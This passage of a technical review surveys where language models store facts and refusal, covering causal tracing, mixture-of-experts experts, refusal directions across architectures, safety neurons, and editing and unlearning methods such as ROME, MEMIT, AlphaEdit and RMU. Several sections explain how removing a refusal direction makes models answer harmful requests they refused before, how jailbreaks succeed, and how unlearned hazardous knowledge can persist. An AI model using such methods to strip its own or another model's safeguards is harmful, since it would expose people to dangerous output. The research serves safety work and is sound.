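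The experimenters started from 1,209 factual prompts, kept those that each model answered correctly, and ran ordinary causal tracing on them. For the diffusion models, they put eight blanks after the prompt, ran the model once, and read the probability of the right answer at the first blank. This leaves out the repeated rounds in which a diffusion model normally fills in its answer. They used only answers that fit in one token.

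All four models had an early site at the last token of the subject, mainly in the MLPs of the early-to-middle layers. In both diffusion models, gradient attribution and MLP knockout agreed closely with tracing on which layers were involved. Dream and Qwen2.5 also had a weaker early attention effect.

However, the peaks were lower and more spread out in the diffusion models. Facts to which a model gives a higher probability tend to produce sharper peaks, and LLaMA-3 gave its answers an average probability of 71%, against 54% for LLaDA. The experimenters therefore compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. For facts at 40–50%, the best restoration recovered 78% of the lost probability in LLaMA-3 but only 14% in LLaDA. At 90–100%, the figures were 86% and 49%. Dream's peak was also lower than Qwen2.5's at every probability level, though the gap was smaller.

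LLaDA has the same site without left-to-right training, which is evidence against the strong claim that left-to-right reading produces the location. Reading order could still make recall more concentrated. Dream is the better evidence for this, since it started as Qwen2.5 and ended up with a lower peak. However, its extra training or the blanks that the experimenters appended for the test could also have contributed to the lower peak.

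Three more pairs gave broadly similar results. In five of the six models, the early MLP effect was strongest at the last token of the subject. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, it was strongest at the first. The location may therefore shift within the subject's name, but it stayed in the early layers in all these models. A more diffuse peak still matters for safety edits, because an edit at one site would change less of what the model uses to recall the fact.

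### Which expert holds a fact?

In a mixture-of-experts model, an MLP layer may contain more than a hundred experts, so a developer who finds the layer that stores a fact still has to find which experts the fact depends on. If the fact depended on only one or two, the developer could delete those and keep the rest.

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three mixture-of-experts models with three dense models, whose MLPs are not split into experts. Each component's score was how much its output directly raised the log-probability of the right answer. The contribution of the MLPs peaked 83–85% of the way through the mixture-of-experts models and 78–90% of the way through the dense ones. Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, peaked at 83.3%, and the dense model Mistral-7B at 83.2%. Splitting the MLPs made little difference to how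 deep in the model their contribution peaked. These figures are compatible with the early sites described above, because a score based on direct contributions favours layers that push the model toward its final answer.

Li and colleagues then blocked the experts that contained the most high-scoring neurons for each kind of fact. They measured the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For capital cities in Qwen1.5-MoE, blocking the top five experts lowered the score only from 0.71 to 0.68, but blocking ten lowered it to 0.40. For people's birthplaces, blocking ten lowered it only from 0.85 to 0.81. In OLMoE, a model with fewer layers and no shared expert, the capital-city score fell from 1.0 to 0.76 and the birthplace score from 0.82 to 0.60.

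They conclude that greater depth and shared experts make a model more robust to losing experts. The abstract gives OLMoE's loss on geography as 76%, but the detailed results show that its score fell *to* 0.76, a loss of 24%. Contrary to their conclusion, Qwen1.5-MoE lost more on the same facts, about 44%, although OLMoE did worse on the other kinds of fact they reported in detail.

Another of their tests shows how much routed experts depend on the shared ones. Qwen1.5-MoE placed the right answer in its top ten for 3% of prompts when it used only its shared experts, and for none when it used only the highest-ranked routed expert. With both, it reached 82%, close to the full model's 85%. Recalling a fact therefore depends partly on components outside the routed experts.

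*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* tests individual experts by restoration. The experimenters used 256 facts for each of two models, using half to choose a layer and an expert and the other half to test the choice. They first restored the combined output of all active experts in a layer. In the best layer, they then restored one expert's contribution at a time, keeping the router's choices fixed.

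Expert 69 in layer 44 was selected from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. On the test facts, restoring this expert alone had 51.4% of the effect of restoring the whole layer. The benefit disappeared when the expert's output came from a different fact, so its contribution was specific to the fact. However, restoring this expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

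The result was different in Mixtral, where the selected expert helped less than the other expert active on the same prompt. The two together did better than randomly chosen pairs, so the effect came from the pair. The researchers suggest that Qwen's finer division into 128 experts may allow narrower roles, but the two models also differ in training data and in many other ways.

Deleting expert 69 would be an imprecise way to remove one fact. The experimenters considered only experts active on at least half of the facts in the selection set, so this one takes part in recalling many of them. They intervened only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The experiment can't show whether the expert stores facts or helps turn information from earlier layers into an answer.

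### Switching experts off

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for experts that matter to one particular fact. A model may answer a question correctly in Romanian but wrongly in Bengali, so they asked hundreds of questions in 12 to 42 languages and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert. For each question, they selected up to 25 experts that received more weight in the languages with right answers. They excluded experts that were prominent across many questions, as well as the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the language itself.

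They then switched off the selected experts and asked the questions again. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 5,760 routed experts, switching off an average of about 20 made 48.0% of the right answers wrong. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off about 17 of 6,144 experts made 35.5% wrong. Switching off the same number of random experts made only 4–5% wrong. Switching off experts selected for a different question made about 7% wrong, which is good evidence that the method finds components specific to a fact and not just ones the model needs for answering questions.

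The selected experts were scattered across the layers, and most were selected for only one question. (The search in Qwen3 excluded the last six layers, so it could not have found expert 69 in layer 44.) Many facts also survived when the experts were switched off. GLM lost the right answer in every language for only 69 of the 381 questions. Switching experts off also corrected about 4% of the models' initially wrong answers. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that a model can sometimes reach the same fact by another route, and that this probably also happens undetected when a right answer stays right.

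The method needs wrong answers to compare with right ones, so it works only on facts that a model gets right inconsistently. It was markedly less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. A developer who hoped to remove dangerous virology by deleting experts would therefore need to know how reliably the model produces it. A detail that the model gets right in only some languages might depend on twenty experts, but the model could have other ways to retrieve well-learned material that this search wouldn't find.

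## Is harmful knowledge stored separately from refusal?

For a safety edit, "separately" means that the edit can remove either harmful knowledge or refusal and leave the other in place. There is good evidence that an edit can remove refusal and leave the knowledge, because when researchers suppress refusal, models give answers they previously declined to give. Researchers know much less about where models store the harmful knowledge.

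### Looking for hazardous knowledge directly

Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, searched for the attention heads that matter most for hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 32 layers. The search is the first step of their unlearning method, ALMPU. They froze the model's weights and gave each head a set of adjustable multipliers *A*, one for each number in the head's output *z*:

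new *z* = (1 + *A*) × *z*

They then trained the multipliers to make the model better at predicting hazardous biology text, with a penalty that kept most of them near zero. They scored each head's sensitivity by how far its multipliers ended up from zero. The highest scores clustered in layers 5 to 9. RMU usually changes this model at layer 7, in the middle of that range.

A head's high score is weak evidence that it stores harmful knowledge. Tian and Zhou scored only attention heads, so MLPs could matter more. They also report no comparison with harmless biology text, so the selected heads may just help the model with technical prose. Selecting these heads also made little difference to the removal itself. The model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 64.6% to 29.9% with the selected heads, and to 30.8% with a random quarter of the heads in one layer. This is unsurprising, because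 ALMPU removes knowledge with RMU's objective and uses the heads mainly to make the removal harder to reverse.

Another measurement by Tian and Zhou pointed to later layers. When they converted the unedited model's intermediate states into answers, accuracy on the biology questions peaked in layers 17 to 22. Both results could be right, since heads in the early layers may help the model process the question, with the answer becoming readable only later.

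*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports an attempt to suppress cyberattack knowledge in the same model by redirecting the activations at one layer while the model ran, without changing the weights. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, and the MMLU score fell by less than one point. The choice of layer mattered more than it had for memorised facts about people, which the experimenters attribute to the reasoning that WMDP questions require. As with causal tracing, the result doesn't show that the chosen layer stores the knowledge.

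### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

Hazardous knowledge may also differ from other things that developers want to remove. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared it with toxic language, such as insults and abuse, in four models with 7–8 billion parameters. For knowledge, they used a variant of RMU. Like RMU, it minimises a sum of two terms:

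loss = forget term + α × retain term

The forget term applies RMU's push toward a random direction, and the retain term keeps activations on ordinary text close to the original model's. The number α sets the balance between the two, and Atil and colleagues let the training process adjust it.

Using the same objective on toxic text lowered toxicity by only 2–3%, while an objective designed for toxicity lowered it by 6–24%. To design the second objective, they trained linear probes for toxicity at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones). Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, so no single direction represented toxicity throughout the model. The new objective therefore used a separate direction for each of nine layers. In tests on Llama, changing only one or two layers left toxicity near its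 original level.

These results suggest that toxicity is spread across many layers. They don't show that dangerous knowledge is more concentrated, because the knowledge edits often failed too. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retained general knowledge into one score, and ordinary RMU barely changed that score in three of the four models. Their own variant of RMU scored zero on Llama-3.1-8B, which under their formula means that general knowledge fell roughly to the level of guessing. If an objective barely removes knowledge from a model, its failure to remove toxicity is little evidence of how the two differ.

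Toxicity also differs from refusal. On refusal, Atil and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues, who compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model. Where the models stored facts stayed largely the same, but their refusal directions changed substantially. This comparison is more relevant, although it concerns factual knowledge in general rather than hazardous knowledge.

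### The refusal direction

The idea of a refusal direction became influential through work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. They averaged a model's activations on harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other. As Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, write it, the direction *u* at a given layer is

*u* = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

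Each μ is an average activation vector, and the division gives *u* a length of 1. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so *u* is (0.8, 0.6).

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction by intervening on the model and checking that its refusals depended on that direction. Removing the direction from a model's activations makes the model answer many harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Later researchers found that refusal involves several directions, of which this is a dominant one.

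Refusal also seems to form later in training than much of what a model knows. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from many points in training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text had almost stopped changing by the end of pretraining (cosine 0.999), and post-training then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model, where its cosine with the closest equivalent was 0.155, compared with up to about 0.07 for matched random directions. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% of requests to zero in one test and changed the moral-judgement score by only 0.02.

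A model learns about both morality and virology mainly in pretraining, though understanding one is different from knowing the other. Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of the activations between matched requests to see what refusal responds to. In OLMo-3, refusal responded to signs of harm and very little to broader moral content. In Llama-3.1-8B, it responded to both, so the link between refusal and what a model understands may vary by model family.

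In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for hazardous concepts inside models that refuse harmful requests. They trained one of two copies of a Qwen1.5 model on harmful answers, then gave both copies the same safety training. Both then refused almost all harmful test requests. The researchers converted each intermediate state into a list of its 20 highest-scoring words. A language model that wasn't told which copy the words came from counted those that named harmful goals or methods. The copies trained on harmful answers had more of these words on average at all three model sizes, mainly in the middle and later layers.

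The difference was small, averaging 0.106 words per list in the model where it was largest, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. It disappeared in the smallest model with a simpler way of converting the states. Yang and colleagues also measured only what they could read from the activations, not what the model used. Even so, models with the same refusal rate can apparently differ in how much hazardous content their activations carry.

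### From a transformer to a state-space model

If refusal depended on attention, a state-space model would need a different mechanism. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. They ran the same prompts through both models and looked for the rotation *R* that best matched the two sets of activations:

choose *R* to minimise Σ ‖*Rx* − *y*‖²

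Here *x* is Llama's activation on a prompt and *y* is Falcon-Mamba's on the same prompt. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't reshape one model's activations to fit the other's.

The experimenters then rotated a probe trained to detect harmful prompts in Llama and applied it to Falcon-Mamba. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The rotated probe scored 1.00, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33.

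Because perfect scores of 1.00 can't show differences between probes, the researchers also trained the probes and fitted the rotation on seven categories of harmful prompts and tested on the eighth, holding out each category in turn. On the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the rotated probe scored 0.75. Across two source transformers, Llama and Mistral-7B, the rotated probe beat the mismatched control in all 16 tests.

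To test whether the rotated direction affects behaviour, they removed it and used a language model to judge how many harmful requests each model then answered. They compared this with removing a random direction.

| Model and site | Unchanged | Llama's refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
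| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction raised the rate to 41.5%, and removing Llama's direction from it had about the same effect. The answers were coherent, so the model could still produce the material it had been refusing to provide. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, which uses a different kind of recurrence, because removing a random direction also had a large effect. In Zamba2, a hybrid model, refusals depended mainly on the Mamba layers.

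Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the architectures share one refusal representation. Their behavioural results show that a transformer's refusal direction can be useful in a state-space model, but a shared representation is harder to establish because a rotation can turn any single direction into any other. A rotation fitted on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts may only line up the main difference between the two groups in each model. The rotated probe would then do poorly on the same categories as the model's own probe, as it did here. Fitting the rotation on text unrelated to harm would be a stricter test.

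Another result gives the claim some support. When the experimenters had only a few labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba, a direction transferred from Llama detected an unfamiliar category of harm better than one estimated from those prompts alone. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the transferred direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts, while the estimated one detected 62.8%. The transferred direction had an advantage, however, because it also drew on plentiful labelled examples for Llama.

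### Estimating the direction from a layer's fresh output

The choice of where to estimate the refusal direction mattered a great deal. Bosco and Srinivasan estimated one direction from a layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream, and another from the accumulated stream. They added each direction to the activations to strengthen refusal against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training.

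Without any intervention, the jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time in Falcon-Mamba. Adding the direction from the fresh output cut this to 6%, whether the experimenters added it to the fresh output or to the residual stream. With the direction from the residual stream, the measured rate was 100%, but much of that was broken, repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance. The difference was similar but smaller in Mistral-7B, where the jailbreaks succeeded 15% or 23% of the time with the first direction, depending on where the experimenters added it, and 48% of the time with the second.

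The residual stream still contains information about harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the residual stream could separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. In Falcon-Mamba, steering with the residual direction could also strengthen refusal while keeping the output coherent, but only within a narrow range of low strengths. The fresh output matters mainly for finding a direction that reliably controls behaviour.

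A model can also recognise harmful prompts but almost never refuse them. Codestral-Mamba-7B, a state-space model for writing code, has had little safety training. A probe on its activations detected harmful prompts perfectly, but the model rarely refused them, and amplifying its refusal direction never made it refuse coherently. This fits a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025), described in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at a later token.

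### Compact or entangled?

A direction in a model's activations could be produced by few or many components. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* that there are few. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then gave a copy of each additional safety training. They compared each MLP neuron's activations in the two versions on the same generated text and called the 20,000 neurons that differed most, 3–6% of the total, "safety neurons".

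To test the safety neurons, Chen and colleagues had the version without safety training write answers. At every new token, they replaced its safety neurons' activations with those from the safety-trained version. This made the answers much safer, while replacing the activations of random neurons in the same layers had no effect. They report recovering over 90% of safety performance. In their main results, the effect works out at 102% of the improvement from safety training for Llama-2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, it was 71–82%.

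The training method partly explains this result. It could only rescale activations within MLPs, so its effects had to come through MLP neurons, whereas ordinary safety training can change the whole model. The neurons also weren't specific to safety. About 15,000 of them were among the neurons that changed most when the same models were trained to be helpful. Copying those neurons' activations from a helpfulness-trained version into the safety-trained one made the safety-trained version more helpful and less safe.

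*Tripwire* (2026) used another method to identify 2,500 safety neurons per model and found hardly any in the early layers. They were most common in layers 12–16 of Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, and in layers 15–21 of Qwen2.5-7B. In the tracing experiments on harmless facts, the main recall sites in Qwen2.5 were in the early layers. These results are consistent with knowledge and refusal being stored in different places, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

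Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, challenge the idea that safety has its own set of directions. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base weights from the safety-trained weights and took the directions that accounted for most of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions.

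The directions amplified both kinds of training more than random directions did, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. In the reverse experiment, models were fine-tuned on maths data with 20% harmful examples, and the part of the change along the safety directions was removed. This reduced harmfulness and maths performance together. In the models' activations, the main directions for harmful prompts also overlapped with those for maths prompts, sometimes by more than the directions for two sets of harmful prompts overlapped with each other.

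These findings are compatible with a refusal direction. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that account for most of the variation in the activations. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3, which was not one of the five models Ponkshe and colleagues studied, ranked in the lowest tenth by variance. Their comparison could easily miss a direction ranked that low, and in a broader comparison one direction among hundreds would hardly affect the score. Weight changes throughout a model can also combine to produce a single direction in its activations.

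The overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons supports Ponkshe and colleagues' view that safety is entangled with general learning. Together, the experiments suggest that refusal depends on a compact signal in the activations, produced by components that also have other functions. Someone could disrupt that signal without erasing much knowledge, but developers would struggle to protect the components without restricting other learning.

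### Editing only one of the two

An edit that only strengthens refusal leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps it there deliberately. The method trains a model to give hazardous answers when a special marker opens its reply and to refuse otherwise. The operator's software can insert the marker, but users can't do so through their messages. The paper acknowledges that someone might get around this restriction. Anyone running a downloaded copy could insert the marker, so the method is better suited to models that stay on a developer's servers.

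An edit that removes only knowledge has a different weakness. It covers only the chosen subjects, so if the model's refusal later fails, the model may still help with other harms, such as fraud or harassment.

Removing knowledge could also affect refusal indirectly. RMU changes Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous text at layer 7, and most of the safety neurons that *Tripwire* found in other models were in later layers. If Zephyr is similar, its safety neurons would receive altered activations, and the model might refuse hazardous requests more or less often. Tian and Zhou, like Atil and colleagues, tested what their models knew after the edits but didn't measure refusal, so their results don't show whether this happens. None of the studies above located hazardous knowledge and refusal in the same model with the same method, so a developer who edits one needs to test both afterwards.

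## How is knowledge edited or removed once a place has been chosen?

After choosing a layer, a developer has to decide how to change its weights. The best-known method for editing single facts is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing.

### ROME: one new value for one key

Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as a separate key-value pair. Meng and colleagues instead treat the MLP's whole second matrix, *W*, as one memory. A key *k* is the full list of neuron activations that enters *W*, and its value is *Wk*, the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers.

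Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key. The experimenters run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings and average the activations at the last token of the name. Call the result *k*ₑ.
2. Find the value. With the weights frozen, they search for an MLP output *v*ₑ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the edit changes the location and not much else.
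3. Change *W* so that *k*ₑ produces *v*ₑ.

Many different changes to *W* would complete the third step, and Meng and colleagues choose the one that disturbs the other stored values least. Let *D* be the change to *W*, and let the columns of *K* be the keys already in the memory. If *W* fits the existing keys and values as well as any matrix could, the problem is to

minimise ‖*DK*‖² subject to *Dk*ₑ = *v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ

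The first part is the total squared shift in the old values. Setting its derivative to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier Λ for the condition, gives *DC* = Λ*k*ₑᵀ, where *C* = *KK*ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by *C*⁻¹ gives the form of the update, and the condition then fixes Λ:

*D* = Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ) ÷ (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

The update is "rank-one", meaning it is one column vector multiplied by one row vector. *C* measures how heavily the existing keys use each direction. Nobody can list all of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from Wikipedia text.

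For any other key *k*, the value shifts by

*Dk* = (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ) × (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) ÷ (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

The first factor is the change in the edited fact's value, and the rest is the share of that change that spills over to *k*.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a memory's keys and values have two numbers each, and *W* has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). We first assume that the old keys use both directions equally, so *C* is the identity matrix and drops out of the formula. The edit should change the value of the key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (0, 4), a change of (−2, 4). The formula gives *D* the rows (−2, 0) and (4, 0), so the new matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (4, 3).

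| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 100% |
| (0, 1), an unrelated fact | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 0% |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar fact | (2.2, 1.8) | (0.6, 5.0) | 80% |

The unrelated key is at a right angle to the edited one, so its value stays the same. The similar key points in nearly the same direction, so its value takes on most of the change.

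*C* matters when some keys are more common than others. If the similar key appears ten times in the memory and the other two appear once each, the best update shifts the similar key by only about 17% of the change, but shifts the unrelated key by about 104% in the opposite direction. Minimising the total disturbance protects common keys by disturbing rare ones more. A real edit can avoid the other keys much more easily because it has thousands of directions available instead of two.

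Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that editing methods try to write into a model. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on nearly all of the 7,500 statements tested and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model favoured the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer succeeded on all the statements, but the model then favoured the right answer on only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

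An edited model also generates false details to fit its new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine. ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark, which would need a second edit.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts across several layers

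ROME's edits interfere with one another as they accumulate. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from it, writes many facts at once:

*D* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of *K*₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of *R* are the changes required in their values. *C*₀ is an estimate of *C*, scaled to set how much weight the old facts receive. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to produce exactly its new value, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error, and so trades accuracy on the new facts against accuracy on the old ones. In the worked example, with the identity matrix as *C*₀, MEMIT would give the edited key the value (1, 2), halfway between the old value and the intended one.

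MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, causal tracing pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first computes the state layer 8 should produce for each fact, then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, with layer 8 supplying the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer because the edit alters the input to the next.

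After 10,000 edits, GPT-J favoured the new answer for 98.9% of the facts and 88.6% of the rephrased prompts, while its score on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME instead, all three scores were about 50%, no better than chance, and its performance had begun to decline by 32 edits. With only a few edits, ROME generalised better to new wordings, probably because it requires an exact match.

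MEMIT can edit ten thousand facts, but Meng and colleagues say it does not cover procedural knowledge. A developer could use it to falsify individual facts within a laboratory protocol, but would first have to list them and choose a false answer for each.

### AlphaEdit: avoiding the directions in use

In practice, models are often edited repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that making single MEMIT edits one after another steadily damaged neighbouring facts in GPT-J, although the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

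Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent this damage by restricting where an update can go. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, *K*₀, as the knowledge to preserve, and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix *P* strips everything else from the update. Because the projected update has no effect on the preserved keys,

(*W* + *DP*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

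so their values stay the same however large *D* is. Another term in the objective protects facts from earlier edits.

This guarantee is approximate, because real keys use every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how heavily the keys use it, is at most 0.01. The guarantee also covers only the facts in the sample. In the worked example, suppose that all the preserved keys lie along (0, 1) and that the developer now edits the similar key, (0.8, 0.6). The projection keeps (0, 1) fixed, whereas ROME with *C* as the identity would shift it by 60% of the change. However, the whole edit now has to go through the first entry, so an unlisted key at (1, 0) shifts by 125% instead of 80%. (This ignores AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates.)

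When Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% and MEMIT on 65.7%. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and its edits lowered the model's score on similar subjects from 89.5% to 67.9%, though MEMIT did more damage.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores as the original study at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, however, all four models they tested favoured the new answer only 48–49% of the time. GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000 edits, but they could not explain this recovery, and it may be an artefact. After about 5,000 edits, Llama-3-8B also became much worse at telling requests it should refuse from ones it should answer, so a long series of factual edits can weaken refusal.

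In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction, the edited models also wrote incoherent text, even where the probability scores looked good. The researchers couldn't tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. CounterFact's main score only compares the probabilities of two answers, so it would miss this kind of damage.

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but succeeded on only 45% of edits in Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra step in Gemma-2 that rescales the MLP's output before it joins the residual stream, since AlphaEdit's calculation assumes no such step exists. Phi-3 also scored close to 50%, but it had done so before editing, which suggests the test wasn't measuring its knowledge properly.

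### MEND: a network that learns to edit

MEND is older than ROME and does not rely on a theory of how the MLP stores facts. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, start from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use to correct the model on one example. For a single token, this gradient is already rank-one: δ*u*ᵀ, where *u* is the input to the weight matrix and δ measures how the error depends on its output. Small editor networks convert *u* and δ into adjusted vectors *ũ* and δ̃, and the edited matrix is

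*W* − αδ̃*ũ*ᵀ

where α is a learned step size. Working with the two vectors keeps the editors small. For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000, an editor needs 20,000 inputs instead of 100 million.

Mitchell and colleagues train the editors on many practice edits. After an edit that changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the loss penalizes wrong answers to a rephrased question ("Who is the UK PM?") and changes in the model's predictions on an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for. The editors thus learn from examples to make edits that apply to other wordings and leave other facts alone, which is the purpose of *C* in ROME.

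This training prepares them for single edits more than for large batches. In Meng and colleagues' comparison on GPT-J, MEND worked for one edit, deteriorated rapidly by six, and had become completely ineffective before 1,000.

### RMU: removing a whole subject

All four editors need to be told what the model should say instead. RMU needs only two collections of text: a forget set of hazardous documents and a retain set of ordinary ones. Written out in full, the forget and retain terms that Li and colleagues combine are distances between activations at one chosen layer:

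loss = mean ‖*h*(*x*_forget) − *cu*‖² + α × mean ‖*h*(*x*_retain) − *h*₀(*x*_retain)‖²

Here *h* is the activation in the model during unlearning, and *h*₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far along *u* the target lies.

The first term pulls the activation of every hazardous token toward the same meaningless point. If this term reached zero, all these tokens would have identical activations at that layer, and the later layers could not distinguish one pathogen from another. If α is 100, moving an ordinary token's activation by 0.5 adds 100 × 0.5² = 25 to the loss, as much as leaving a hazardous token's activation at a distance of 5 from its target.

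Training changes only a small window of MLP layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for altering activations indiscriminately, because hazardous and harmless knowledge can share the same features. The retain term protects harmless knowledge only to the extent that the retain set includes text that uses those shared features. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that the weight changes are hard to interpret, so a developer can't inspect them to see what the model has lost.

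Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered WMDP scores substantially while mostly preserving general ability. In their tests, neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts recovered the lost knowledge, but later researchers recovered it by other means.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Two other unlearning methods work on the model's output instead of its activations. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective, so that the model learns to give hazardous text a lower probability:

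minimise mean log π(*y* | *x*)

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to a hazardous continuation *y* after the prompt *x*. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the training keeps pushing even when the text has become extremely unlikely, and it can ruin the model's other abilities. Developers often add ordinary training on a retain set, but Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, point out that the larger of the two gradients may then dominate. They also stress that gradient ascent does not retrace the original training backwards. It sends the model along a new path, which leaves much of its internal representation intact.

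Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade as it succeeds. It compares the current probability with that of the original model, π₀:

minimise (2/β) × mean log(1 + *r*^β), where *r* = π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)

Differentiating this gives the same gradient as before, multiplied by 2*r*^β ÷ (1 + *r*^β). At the start *r* is 1, so the multiplier is also 1. With β = 1, the multiplier drops to about 0.18 by the time the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. Training therefore slows down before it ruins the model.

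NPO has a different weakness, the "squeezing effect". The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so any probability that the hazardous sentence loses must go to other outputs. Shankar and colleagues report that much of it can go to paraphrases, so the model may give the same information in other words even though it no longer produces the exact sentence it was trained against.

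### Using editors to change harmful behaviour

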